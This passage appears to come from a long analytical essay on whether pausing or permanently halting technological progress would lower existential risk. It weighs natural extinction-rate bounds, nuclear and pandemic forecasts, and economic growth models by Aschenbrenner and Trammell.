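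The statement does not specify how much agreement would count as a consensus, or who would judge. Public buy-in is also separate from safety, because people might reject a machine that every expert considered safe. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have based this on the finding that only 5% support today's unregulated development. But a person can want regulation without opposing a race, so the 64% figure is better evidence of support for the ban.

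The prohibition would leave people free to build AI tools for medicine, energy and education. The line between these tools and prohibited systems may be hard to draw, because developers often learn what a system can do only after training it. Critics have also revived the older objections. Mindplex's opinion article *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) dismisses the proposed ban as futile and potentially dangerous, which is close to what More wrote about Joy.

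### Scope and length

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | The most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and nuclear weapons | Nothing specified |
| Kurzweil | Particular designs, such as machines that can replicate in the wild | Nothing specified |
| Jonas | Any technology that seriously threatens humanity | The threat ceasing to be credible |
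| Persson and Savulescu | Nothing outright | Does not apply |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Development of more capable AI, worldwide | A large enough advance in understanding |
| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus and public support |

All of these writers think that people cannot learn to handle the worst dangers by trial and error, because humanity might not survive the first serious failure. Jonas thinks that human foresight has fallen behind technology, while Persson and Savulescu think that morality has. Joy adds that dangerous knowledge, once published, is available to everyone.

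The cause of the danger largely determines how long a halt would have to last. If AI is dangerous because nobody understands how to control it, research during a halt could remove the danger and allow the halt to end. If engineered pathogens are dangerous because a few people will always want to use them, the halt would have to continue until someone found a reliable defence or a way to change people. Joy had little faith in defences, and he did not estimate how dangerous the world would be during the halt.

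## How much natural risk would a halted civilization face?

A civilization that gave up new technology would still face asteroids, volcanic eruptions and new diseases, even if it dealt with every danger of its own making. These natural hazards are part of h, which is the annual hazard rate of staying put in the break-even formula.

Humans have never gone extinct, so nobody can measure the extinction rate directly. Adding up the risks from known hazards would miss undiscovered ones. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead based their estimate on how long humanity has survived. If the natural extinction rate were high, humanity would probably have died out long ago, whether from a known hazard or an unknown one.

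### The track record

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. By the survival formula, a constant extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would have given them about two chances in a billion of lasting this long, so we can dismiss that rate. At 1 in 87,000 they would have had a 10% chance, which makes the rate doubtful but possible. At 1 in a million they would have had an 82% chance. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the risk and can't distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion.

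The bound depends on when we start counting and on how unlikely our survival must be before we reject a rate:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (older Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
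| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Later work cites the paper for a bound of 1 in 870,000. This is the least cautious bound in the paper because it combines the longest record with the weaker standard of evidence. It also uses the survival of a genus as evidence about a single species. Most species of *Homo* died out, and a genus is more likely to survive than any particular species within it.

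Other fossils give a rough check. Among hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant hazard rate, a median of 620,000 years corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 890,000 a year, almost exactly the lowest bound. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is about 1 in 560,000, which is above that bound. Humans have a wider range and a more varied diet than most mammals, so their rate may well be lower. But 1 in 87,000 is a safer figure to rely on, and all these estimates are well below it.

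### Observer selection

If humanity had died out, no one would be here to study the record. Natural hazards may therefore be much deadlier than they look, and our ancestors may have survived them only by luck. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic shadow* that people who rely on observed frequencies will systematically underestimate the probability of any catastrophe that leaves no observers.

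To test for this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a stage that humans must reach before they can date fossils and study their own survival. They then recalculated the bounds given that humans had reached it. In the simplest of their four models, the chance of reaching the stage is the same each year. Even if reaching it would normally take billions of years, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

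The effect is small because in a very dangerous world, most species that developed science would have done so early. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years, and science typically takes a million years to develop. A few lucky species would still develop science, but on average they would do so after only about 1,000 years. Our much longer history is therefore evidence that our world is not that dangerous.

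In one further model, the chance of reaching the stage rises over time, and in another, reaching it takes several steps. Both give similar results unless early success is almost impossible. In the last model, science takes a fixed time to develop, such as 195,000 years. Any observers would then find at least 195,000 years of survival behind them, however dangerous the world was, so we could learn almost nothing about the risk from our own record.

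Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible, because chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change. They note that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while this became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This shows that the timing of one early step could vary widely. But many steps separate art and stone blades from carbon dating, and the timing of the later ones may have been less flexible.

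The record of other mammals is better evidence, since we would be here to read it whether or not those species had survived. Thomas (2024) goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that observer selection does not bias estimates from the historical record at all. The original bounds would then need no correction, and even if he is wrong, they need only a small one, unless science really does take a nearly fixed amount of time.

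### Asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars

The bounds can also be compared with the frequency of particular disasters. A disaster that strikes once in ten million years can't cause more than one extinction in ten million years, even if it is always fatal. The intervals below come from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, except those for solar storms, which come from Baum (2022), *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*.

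| Hazard | Average interval in years | What present technology can do |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 | Find it in advance and perhaps deflect it |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million | Find it in advance; deflection would be much harder |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 km³ | 17,000 or 1.1 million, depending on the study | Limit the famine, but not stop the eruption |
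| Flood basalt (a vast outpouring of lava) | 32 million | Very little |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million | Nothing |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million | Nothing |
| Solar storm as strong as that of 1859 | 100 to 500 | Protect power grids and satellites |

Asteroids are the hazard people can do most about. According to Baum, astronomers have found more than 90% of the large objects that come near the Earth, and none of these is on course to hit it, so the risk for the next century is lower than the long-run average. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and measurably changed its orbit. A halt on AI or pathogen research wouldn't interfere with this work. Even a general halt would leave existing telescopes and rockets in use, though an asteroid several kilometres wide might require something nobody has built yet.

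Large eruptions are more frequent than asteroid strikes, and nobody can prevent them. If they happen every 17,000 years, most can't come close to killing off the species, or we would almost certainly not be here. The worst of the past two million years was at Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) mentions a speculative hypothesis that it left only about a thousand people alive. Later evidence makes this less likely. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. The main danger from such an eruption is that sulphur in the upper atmosphere cools the climate and ruins harvests, so food reserves and plans for emergency farming would save lives.

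Physicists have also considered vacuum collapse, in which space itself changes to a lower energy state and destroys everything the change reaches. It would leave no fossils or survivors, so the fact that we haven't observed one is weak evidence that they are rare. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) therefore devised a bound on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that this observer selection effect doesn't bias. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite it for an interval of more than a billion years between such catastrophes.

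### Natural hazards in a modern world

All these bounds assume that the risk has stayed the same or fallen since prehistory, which is doubtful for disease. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. A pathogen that infected an isolated band of foragers 50,000 years ago might have killed them all and died out with them, leaving no archaeological trace. Today the same pathogen could travel by air between crowded cities. Total human contact with wild animals has also increased because there are more people, and factory farms give viruses another route into humans. Modern medicine reduces the risk, but nobody knows whether it outweighs these increases.

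Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their bounds don't cover risks that have grown. They calculate that modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk from natural disease by at least 14, or by 870 on their lowest bound, for it to carry a risk of extinction above 1 in 1,000 a year. Most of that risk would then be due to human activity, so they would no longer call it natural. But a halted civilization would still face it, because giving up new technology wouldn't end air travel or empty cities.

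Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. Where they knew the death toll, they measured intensity as the share of the world's population killed per year. They found that among severe epidemics, one ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The rate at which epidemics appear has varied ninefold, so no single hazard rate fits the whole period. At the rate of the past two decades or so, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about every 880 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which Marani and colleagues think possible within decades, the interval would fall to about 290 years.

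In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that pandemics that kill most of humanity occur less than 12,000 years apart on average. That interval is probably too short, because their corrected probabilities for a 1918-scale epidemic are only about half those in the abstract. Extending the corrected curve suggests that about once every 21,000 years, an epidemic would kill half the world's population within a year. This is a long extrapolation, since such an epidemic would be almost ninety times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme in the record. Extinction would also require the death of virtually everyone, not just half of humanity.

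Direct estimates of extinction from natural pandemics are much lower, though they are little more than informed guesses. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median probability of 0.05% by 2100, or about 1 in 180,000 a year. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from natural pandemics at 0.01% over a century, or about 1 in a million a year.

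Baum's broader objection is that our long survival as a species is very little evidence about whether civilization will survive. Foragers would not have noticed the solar storm of 1859, which disrupted telegraphs. A similar storm now could damage power grids, and some studies estimate that losses would reach trillions of dollars and recovery would take several years. Baum finds that researchers have hardly studied whether such a storm would bring down civilization, and he does not conclude that it would. He also describes how people could mistake the explosion of a small asteroid for a nuclear attack, and counts seven asteroid impacts between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some military reaction.

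Civilization in any form is only about 10,000 years old. Applying the same method to that shorter record gives an upper bound of about 1 in 4,300 a year at the 10% standard, twenty times weaker than the bound for the species. The bound is weaker because the record is shorter, and it isn't evidence that the risk is actually that high. Whether the difference matters depends on whether survivors of a collapse would rebuild. Bostrom and Ord think they very probably would, while Baum is less confident.

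### How long could a halt last?

At a natural hazard rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the break-even time for a 10% transition risk is 0.105 × 870,000, or about 92,000 years. At 1 in 87,000 it is about 9,200 years, and at 1 in 14,000 it is about 1,500. Because these rates are upper bounds, the true break-even times for natural risk alone are probably longer. Even the very weak bound for civilization gives about 460 years.

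The figures support a temporary delay just as strongly. At 1 in 87,000 a year, waiting a century adds about 0.1% to the risk of extinction, and at 1 in 870,000 about 0.01%. If a century of research would lower a transition risk from 10% to 9%, that reduction would outweigh the natural risk of waiting. A large rise in pandemic risk could change this, but the argument for hurrying would then depend on modern conditions and on whether the new technology would make pandemics less dangerous.

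Over much longer periods, natural risk becomes decisive. At an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, a civilization has a 32% chance of lasting a million years and about one chance in 98,000 of lasting ten million. A lower rate would give it more time, but the Sun is growing brighter and will make the Earth too hot to live on in roughly a billion years. A civilization with advanced technology might shade the planet or settle elsewhere. One that stayed at today's level forever could probably do neither, so permanent stagnation would end in extinction even if every other natural risk were zero. But that gives little reason to rush a dangerous transition within the next few centuries, because waiting a thousand years would use up only about a millionth of the time before the Earth becomes too hot.

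## How much human-made risk would a halt leave in place?

If natural hazards were the only threat, a civilization that halted technology would probably have thousands of years to reverse the halt. Existing weapons and laboratories are a more immediate problem. A halt on new technology limits what people can build, but not how many people learn to build it or how they use it.

### Dangers that don't depend on invention

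Existing nuclear weapons could destroy a country without further research. The online *End Notes* to the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* put the explosive yield of the world's nuclear arsenals in 2019 at about 2.4 billion tonnes. The absence of a third world war is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. MacAskill cites a calculation by the international relations scholar Bear Braumoeller that if the chance of a major war were 2% every year, a given seventy-year period would still have a roughly 25% chance of being peaceful.

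A freeze might make deterrence more stable in one respect, because neither side could invent a way to destroy the other's missiles before they were launched. But it would do nothing about false alarms, and one database that MacAskill cites lists at least 25 close calls during the Cold War.

The danger from pathogens could grow during a halt. Even if the leading laboratories made no more discoveries, students, companies and other countries would keep learning the methods already published. In the earlier example of a million people who could each end civilization, doubling the number of such people doubles the hazard rate, even without new discoveries.

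Accidents would continue too. MacAskill's best estimate is one accidental infection a year for every 250 full-time workers in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Defensive work can also cause accidents. British government reports concluded that the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease probably began with a leak from a company that made vaccines against the disease.

A halted civilization that kept burning fossil fuels would also keep warming the planet. MacAskill guesses that the warming from a given amount of carbon stays roughly the same for ten thousand years, so the damage would accumulate. Existing technology could prevent much of this. France and Sweden almost completely removed fossil fuels from their electricity supply with nuclear reactors designed in the 1970s. Steel and cement are harder to decarbonize, and MacAskill attributes about 9% of emissions to the parts of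 those industries that nobody yet knows how to clean up cheaply.

Burning coal could also make it harder to recover from a collapse of civilization, because survivors would probably need easily mined coal to industrialize again. In 2010, surface coal deposits held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than people obtained from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. A society that halted technological development but ran on coal for centuries would reduce its successors' chance of recovery.

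A general halt would also stop defences from improving, while some threats would keep adapting. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics whether or not chemists are looking for new drugs, so a fixed set of drugs gradually protects fewer people.

### The rocket and the climber

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives the best-known argument that the present is a bad place to stop. It compares humanity to a rocket in mid-flight. A rocket can rest on the launch pad or coast in space, but in between it has to burn fuel to stay up. Trying to make the flight sustainable by cutting fuel consumption until the rocket hovers would only delay the crash. Bostrom concluded that people should look for a sustainable trajectory, which might involve moving quickly through an unsustainable condition.

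MacAskill makes a similar case in his chapter on stagnation. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he compares civilization to a climber on a sheer cliff who will tire and fall if he stops but will be safe at the top. His historical example is a world stuck with 1920s technology, which would have depended on fossil fuels with no good replacement. A world stuck with 2020s technology could handle that problem better, but it would have nuclear weapons, and perhaps engineered pathogens, for as long as it stayed at that level.

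MacAskill doesn't expect stagnation to last forever. He thinks that over many thousands of years some culture would restart growth. He worries about the risk in the meantime, which he calls "purely additive" because people who emerge from stagnation must still face all the dangers of later technologies.

This is true only if nobody uses the wait to reduce the later dangers, for instance by building better ways to settle disputes between governments. MacAskill is mainly worried about stagnation caused by a shortage of researchers. There is less reason to expect such preparation during that kind of stagnation than during a halt that people chose for that purpose.

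The two images also leave no room for safely giving up existing technology. A rocket that runs low on fuel can't return gently to the pad, but states can dismantle warheads, close laboratories and restrict the sale of dangerous materials. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. The rocket comparison suits a society that freezes everything, including its arsenals, but not one that gives up new weapons and then begins dismantling its old ones.

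### Recent estimates

How quickly risk accumulates during a halt depends on the hazard rate, which nobody can measure for nuclear war or engineered pandemics. The best available substitute is to ask informed people for forecasts and record exactly what they were forecasting.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants estimated the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, argued about them in teams and revised them. Catastrophe meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in population below 5,000. The institute later reported two surveys, one in 2024 of 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters, and another in 2025 of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters.

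| Event | Period | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | By 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | By 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people | By 2045 | About 5% | 1% |

The median specialist evidently thought that about one nuclear catastrophe in fifteen would end in extinction, and the median superforecaster about one in fifty. Using the 8% as the risk of extinction in the survival formula would therefore exaggerate that risk more than tenfold.

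The specialists in the 2025 survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. They thought it would rise to 1.5% a year if AI systems could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but in a 2025 test, a system already on the market could do so. A halt on AI after that test would have left the capability in place. However, the specialists thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA would remove most of the increase, bringing the risk back down to about 0.4% a year.

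An older figure comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. MacAskill used three of its questions to infer a 0.6% chance, as of November 2021, that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 95% of people by 2100. Up to 5% of humanity, or about 400 million people, could survive such a pandemic, so even this is not an extinction forecast.

Adding the median estimates for extinction from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens gives about 1.55% by 2100 for the specialists and 0.084% for the superforecasters, or roughly 0.02% and 0.001% a year. At those rates, the risk accumulated during a halt would match a 10% transition risk after about 530 years and 9,800 years respectively. Adding medians from different groups is crude, and most superforecasters were not experts on either subject. But the disagreement matters, because a hazard rate eighteen times higher makes a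 halt the riskier choice eighteen times sooner.

All these forecasts assume that technology keeps advancing, so they include dangers that a halt would prevent. Ord's estimates for the next century, which cover all existential catastrophes, including a collapse with no recovery, list some of these dangers separately. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each, and engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30. Leaving out AI, unforeseen technologies and a mixed group of other human-made risks, the remaining risk would be about 0.3% a century if a halt eliminated all the pandemic risk, and about 3.6% if it eliminated none. The corresponding break-even times are about 3,500 years and 285 years. The truth presumably lies between them, since much of the danger Ord has in mind comes from biotechnology that doesn't exist yet.

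### Constant, rising and falling hazard

The hazard rate of 0.1% a year in the earlier examples is higher than any of these estimates for the risks that would remain, but it is a useful pessimistic starting point for seeing how much survival depends on how the rate changes over time. The table shows the probability of survival if the rate stays at 0.1% a year, and if it starts there and grows or shrinks by 1% of its value each year.

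| Length of the halt | Rising | Constant | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| 300 years | 15% | 74% | 91% |
| 1,000 years | Practically zero | 37% | 90% |

In the falling case the cumulative risk never exceeds a fixed amount, however long the halt lasts. The yearly risks form a geometric series:

0.001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

A cumulative risk of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. A civilization on this path that halted technological development permanently would have about a 90% chance of surviving its own weapons, although it would still face natural hazards. More generally, the cumulative risk is the starting rate divided by the rate of decline. If the hazard shrank by only 0.5% a year, the cumulative risk would be 0.2 and the probability of catastrophe about 18%.

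So human-made dangers need not make stagnation fatal, but the hazard rate has to keep falling for a very long time. At 1% a year, it must fall to a tenth of its original value within about 230 years and to a hundredth within about 460. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 4% a year on average since 1986, which shows that a decline this fast is possible for a few decades. But the risk may not have fallen as fast, because the remaining 12,000 warheads could still destroy many countries, and the chance of anyone using them depends more on relations between governments than on their number.

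A falling hazard rate also doesn't secure long-term survival if it levels off above zero. If it declines towards 0.01% a year, because some weapons can never be ruled out, the probability of survival is 83% after a thousand years but only 34% after ten thousand. A hazard rate that approaches zero too slowly isn't enough either. If it falls to half its original value after a century, a third after two centuries, a quarter after three and so on, the cumulative hazard still grows without limit.

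Uncertainty about the hazard rate makes a long halt look somewhat safer than the average rate suggests. Suppose the rate is constant and equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19% a year. The average is 0.1%, but the probability of surviving a thousand years is 53%, compared with 37% if the rate were known to be 0.1%. Most of that 53% comes from the case where the rate is 0.01%. People who had survived several centuries would have reason to think they were in that case.

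A disaster would be evidence that the risk is higher. In MacAskill's example, someone is 90% confident that civilization has a 1% chance of collapsing in a century at today's technology, and 10% confident that the chance is 40%. The overall probability is about 5%. If civilization collapses and then recovers to the same level of technology, that person should put the chance of a second collapse at about 33%.

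### Would institutions keep improving?

The falling path requires governments to become steadily better at avoiding war and controlling dangerous materials, but there is a serious argument that they would become worse at it. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that rising living standards make societies more tolerant, more democratic and more willing to help the poor, and that long periods of stagnation do the opposite. People judge how well they are doing against both their own past and their neighbours. They mind less if others catch up when nearly everyone is better off than before. When incomes stand still, one person can rise only if another falls, so people become more protective of their position.

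Friedman supported this with the histories of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The Great Depression is the obvious difficulty, since it helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany but led to the New Deal in the United States. Friedman acknowledged the American case as an exception. Joseph Stiglitz, reviewing the book in *Foreign Affairs*, objected that the benefits depend on the kind of growth, because most people gain little if the proceeds go to a few at the top.

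Later evidence also suggests that slow growth is not the whole explanation. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in twenty advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. They found that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, but found no comparable effect after ordinary recessions. A sudden loss that voters can blame on bankers and politicians may therefore do more political damage than a lack of growth. No rich country has stopped growing for a century, so none of these studies covers that case.

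A halt on invention would also stop growth later in some countries than in others. According to MacAskill's notes, the world's median income is $2,438 a year, while the median full-time worker in Britain earns £31,772. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is more than tenfold, and poorer countries could close much of it with technology that already exists. At 2% growth a year, incomes take about 116 years to increase tenfold, so Friedman's problem might not reach most of humanity until the twenty-second century. It would arrive much sooner in the richest countries, which also own most of the nuclear weapons.

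Steady-state economists think the problem is avoidable even then. Herman Daly, who founded the school, distinguished growth (using more materials and energy) from development (making better use of them). Naked Capitalism's *What We Owe the Future* (2023) contrasts Daly and the Canadian economist Peter Victor with MacAskill, and describes their aim as an economy that lets the world last as long as possible for as many people as possible. Victor tested the idea with a computer model of the Canadian economy. Unemployment and poverty rose steeply when he switched growth off, but both fell, along with emissions, when he phased it out over decades with shorter working hours, more help for the poor and a carbon tax.

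This is good evidence that zero growth doesn't have to mean mass unemployment, as long as governments plan for it. It is much weaker evidence that such a society would be politically stable, because Victor had to assume that voters would accept the policies. A steady-state economy, as Daly defines it, limits materials and energy but not technological progress, so its scientists could go on improving vaccines and reactors. Its success therefore would not show that a society could safely stop inventing things.

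Most of the nuclear danger comes from rivalry between armed states, which was not the main concern of either Daly or Victor. A halt could reduce or increase this danger. *What We Owe the Future* quotes the political scientist Greg Cashman, who found that serious crises between great powers have been most likely when the balance of power between them was shifting. The balance would shift less if every country stopped growing at the same time, but it would shift a great deal if some stopped while others caught up, or if one country cheated. MacAskill notes that researchers still dispute whether the shift itself causes wars or the danger comes from the rivals being equally strong.

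The largest reductions in nuclear weapons so far began in the late 1980s, when the Soviet economy was stagnating and its leaders badly wanted to spend less on arms. The collapse that followed left weapons scientists unpaid and nuclear material poorly guarded, so the economic failure that shrank the arsenals also made it easier for others to acquire a bomb.

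## What do economic models say about stopping growth?

Economists have tried to work out how the hazard rate changes as technology advances and people get richer. The best-known attempt is *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner first wrote alone. Later writers cite the 2020 version, in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains. In the model, a larger economy is more dangerous from year to year, but faster growth can still reduce total risk because people get rich enough to switch to safety sooner.

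Aschenbrenner later rewrote the paper with the economist Philip Trammell. Their December 2024 version models the danger of having technology separately from the danger of developing it, and the two models have very different implications for a halt.

### When danger depends on the level of technology

In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A higher level might mean that more people can engineer pathogens, but also that doctors have better vaccines, so the hazard can rise or fall along the way. If technology keeps advancing, civilization passes through each level once, and the cumulative risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

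cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level.

Suppose civilization has to pass through three stages of fifty years each, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.05% a year, and is safe afterwards. The cumulative risk is 0.225 and the probability of survival is 80%. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, the cumulative risk halves, and the probability of survival rises to 89%.

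People living on the faster path could easily think they were on the more dangerous one. Their risk over the first fifty years is 9.5%, compared with 4.9% on the slower path, because they reach the worst stage 25 years earlier. They benefit later, when they also leave that stage earlier. In this model, concern for long-term survival can't be a reason to slow technology down, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in slides for a January 2025 conference that concern for the short term can be, because the early risk is higher.

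If the hazard never falls towards zero, however advanced technology becomes, catastrophe is eventually certain at any rate of growth. Faster growth therefore either raises the probability of surviving indefinitely or leaves it at zero. A permanent halt fixes the hazard at its present level, which reduces that probability to zero. In the example, a civilization that halts at the start of the first stage accumulates as much risk in 225 years as it would have faced by going through all the stages. If it halts at the start of the second stage, it accumulates as much risk in only 58 years as it would have faced by going through the remaining stages.

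Returning to an earlier level of development doesn't help in the long run either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world back to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and heavy industrialization again. With enough repeats, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

The effect of a pause depends on what happens after it. If civilization pauses for 25 years in the first stage and everything afterward happens 25 years late, the probability of survival falls from 80% to 78%. If researchers instead make up the lost time, so that the second stage lasts 25 years rather than 50 and the third begins on schedule, the probability rises to 84%, because civilization spends 25 more years at a hazard of 0.1% a year and 25 fewer at 0.3%. This calculation assumes that catching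 up is not itself dangerous, which is doubtful for AI because of hardware overhang.

### Safety as a luxury

This simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up would mean acting on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. In their next model, the hazard can be expected to fall because richer people are willing to pay more for safety.

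They imagine a single planner who sets policy for the whole world. Technology determines the most that people could consume, and the planner chooses the fraction x that they actually consume. They give up the rest for the sake of safety, for instance by banning dangerous production methods or paying for systems that detect pandemics early. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how fast danger grows with technology, and β measures how strongly a sacrifice of consumption reduces it. If x stays the same, the hazard rises for ever as technology advances, so only policy can make the world safer.

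A crucial assumption is that β is larger than α, which means that a society could lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and spending all its additional capacity on safety. If danger grew faster than this assumption allows, the hazard could fall only if consumption fell. Civilization could then avoid catastrophe only by reducing consumption to nothing, which would effectively end it anyway, and the speed of growth would make no difference.

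How much the planner sacrifices depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra pound worth about 65% less to them. A poor society consumes all it can, because food and heating matter more to it than a small chance of catastrophe. As people get richer, giving up some consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose if civilization ends. The hazard therefore rises, peaks and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

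Their numerical example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, which makes the present year 75. Technology grows at 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, γ is 1.5, and the hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year. They took the hazard rate from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work and chose some of the other values to make the curve easy to see, so the example is an illustration, not a forecast. The planner makes no sacrifices until about year 100, when the hazard rate peaks at roughly 0.18% a year. The probability of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%.

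In this example, the hazard declines so slowly after its peak that the dangerous period lasts for centuries. In the long run it falls by 0.4% of its value each year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve, and over nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the example to calculate the effect of a sudden ten-year leap in technology. Civilization skips the next ten years of the hazard curve, during which the rate would have risen from 0.1% to about 0.12% a year. The cumulative risk falls by

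0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

which multiplies the probability of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011. It rises from 65% to about 65.7%. A ten-year pause that delayed everything else by ten years would lower it by about as much. To make up for that loss, the pause would have to reduce the risk of one later invention from 10% to about 9%.

A permanent halt makes a much bigger difference. The same parameters give approximately these probabilities of survival for a civilization that keeps growing and for one that halts today:

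| Years from now | Continued growth | Permanent halt today |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 90% |
| 250 | 76% | 76% |
| 500 | 69% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 34% |
| For ever | 65% | 0% |

For about two and a half centuries, the halted civilization is at least as likely to have survived as the growing one, because the growing one has to pass through the peak in hazard. After that, the halted civilization's chance of having survived falls steadily further below the growing one's. How long it takes to reach that point depends heavily on today's hazard. If the hazard were a fifth as high, which is close to the specialists' forecasts for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the halted civilization would remain more likely to have survived for roughly 1,200 years.

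Growth can also continue forever but be too slow to prevent catastrophe. In this example, if growth stops being exponential, technology must increase faster than the fifth power of time for civilization to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology increased by the same amount every year, the planner's sacrifices would grow too slowly, and a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually.

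Even without growth, people might come to care more about safety by becoming more patient. Once the planner has begun making sacrifices, halving her discount rate would eventually lower the hazard at any given level of technology by about 43%, about as much as 140 years of growth would. A civilization that had stopped growing could therefore become safer this way, but one such change would only reduce its hazard to a lower constant, and to survive indefinitely it would have to keep finding ways to reduce the hazard further.

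### When development itself is the danger

So far the danger has come from having technology. If it comes from developing technology, the hazard rate depends on how fast people are making discoveries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add speed to the equation:

δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how the hazard rate varies with the speed of technological development. If civilization develops the same technologies twice as fast and x is unchanged, the hazard rate is 2^ζ times as high but lasts half as long, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

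| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 29% lower |
| 1 | Twice as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Twice as high |

A value above 1 would make sense if safety inspectors could properly examine only a few new technologies at a time, so that the dangers of simultaneous experiments compounded one another.

The case where ζ is 1 corresponds to the "Russian roulette" model that the economist Charles Jones published in 2016, in which each discovery carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Suppose there are a hundred discoveries to make, each with a 1% chance of ending civilization. The probability of surviving all of them is 37%, whether people make them in a century or a millennium. Slowing down therefore doesn't improve the chance of survival, but stopping after ten discoveries raises it to 90%.

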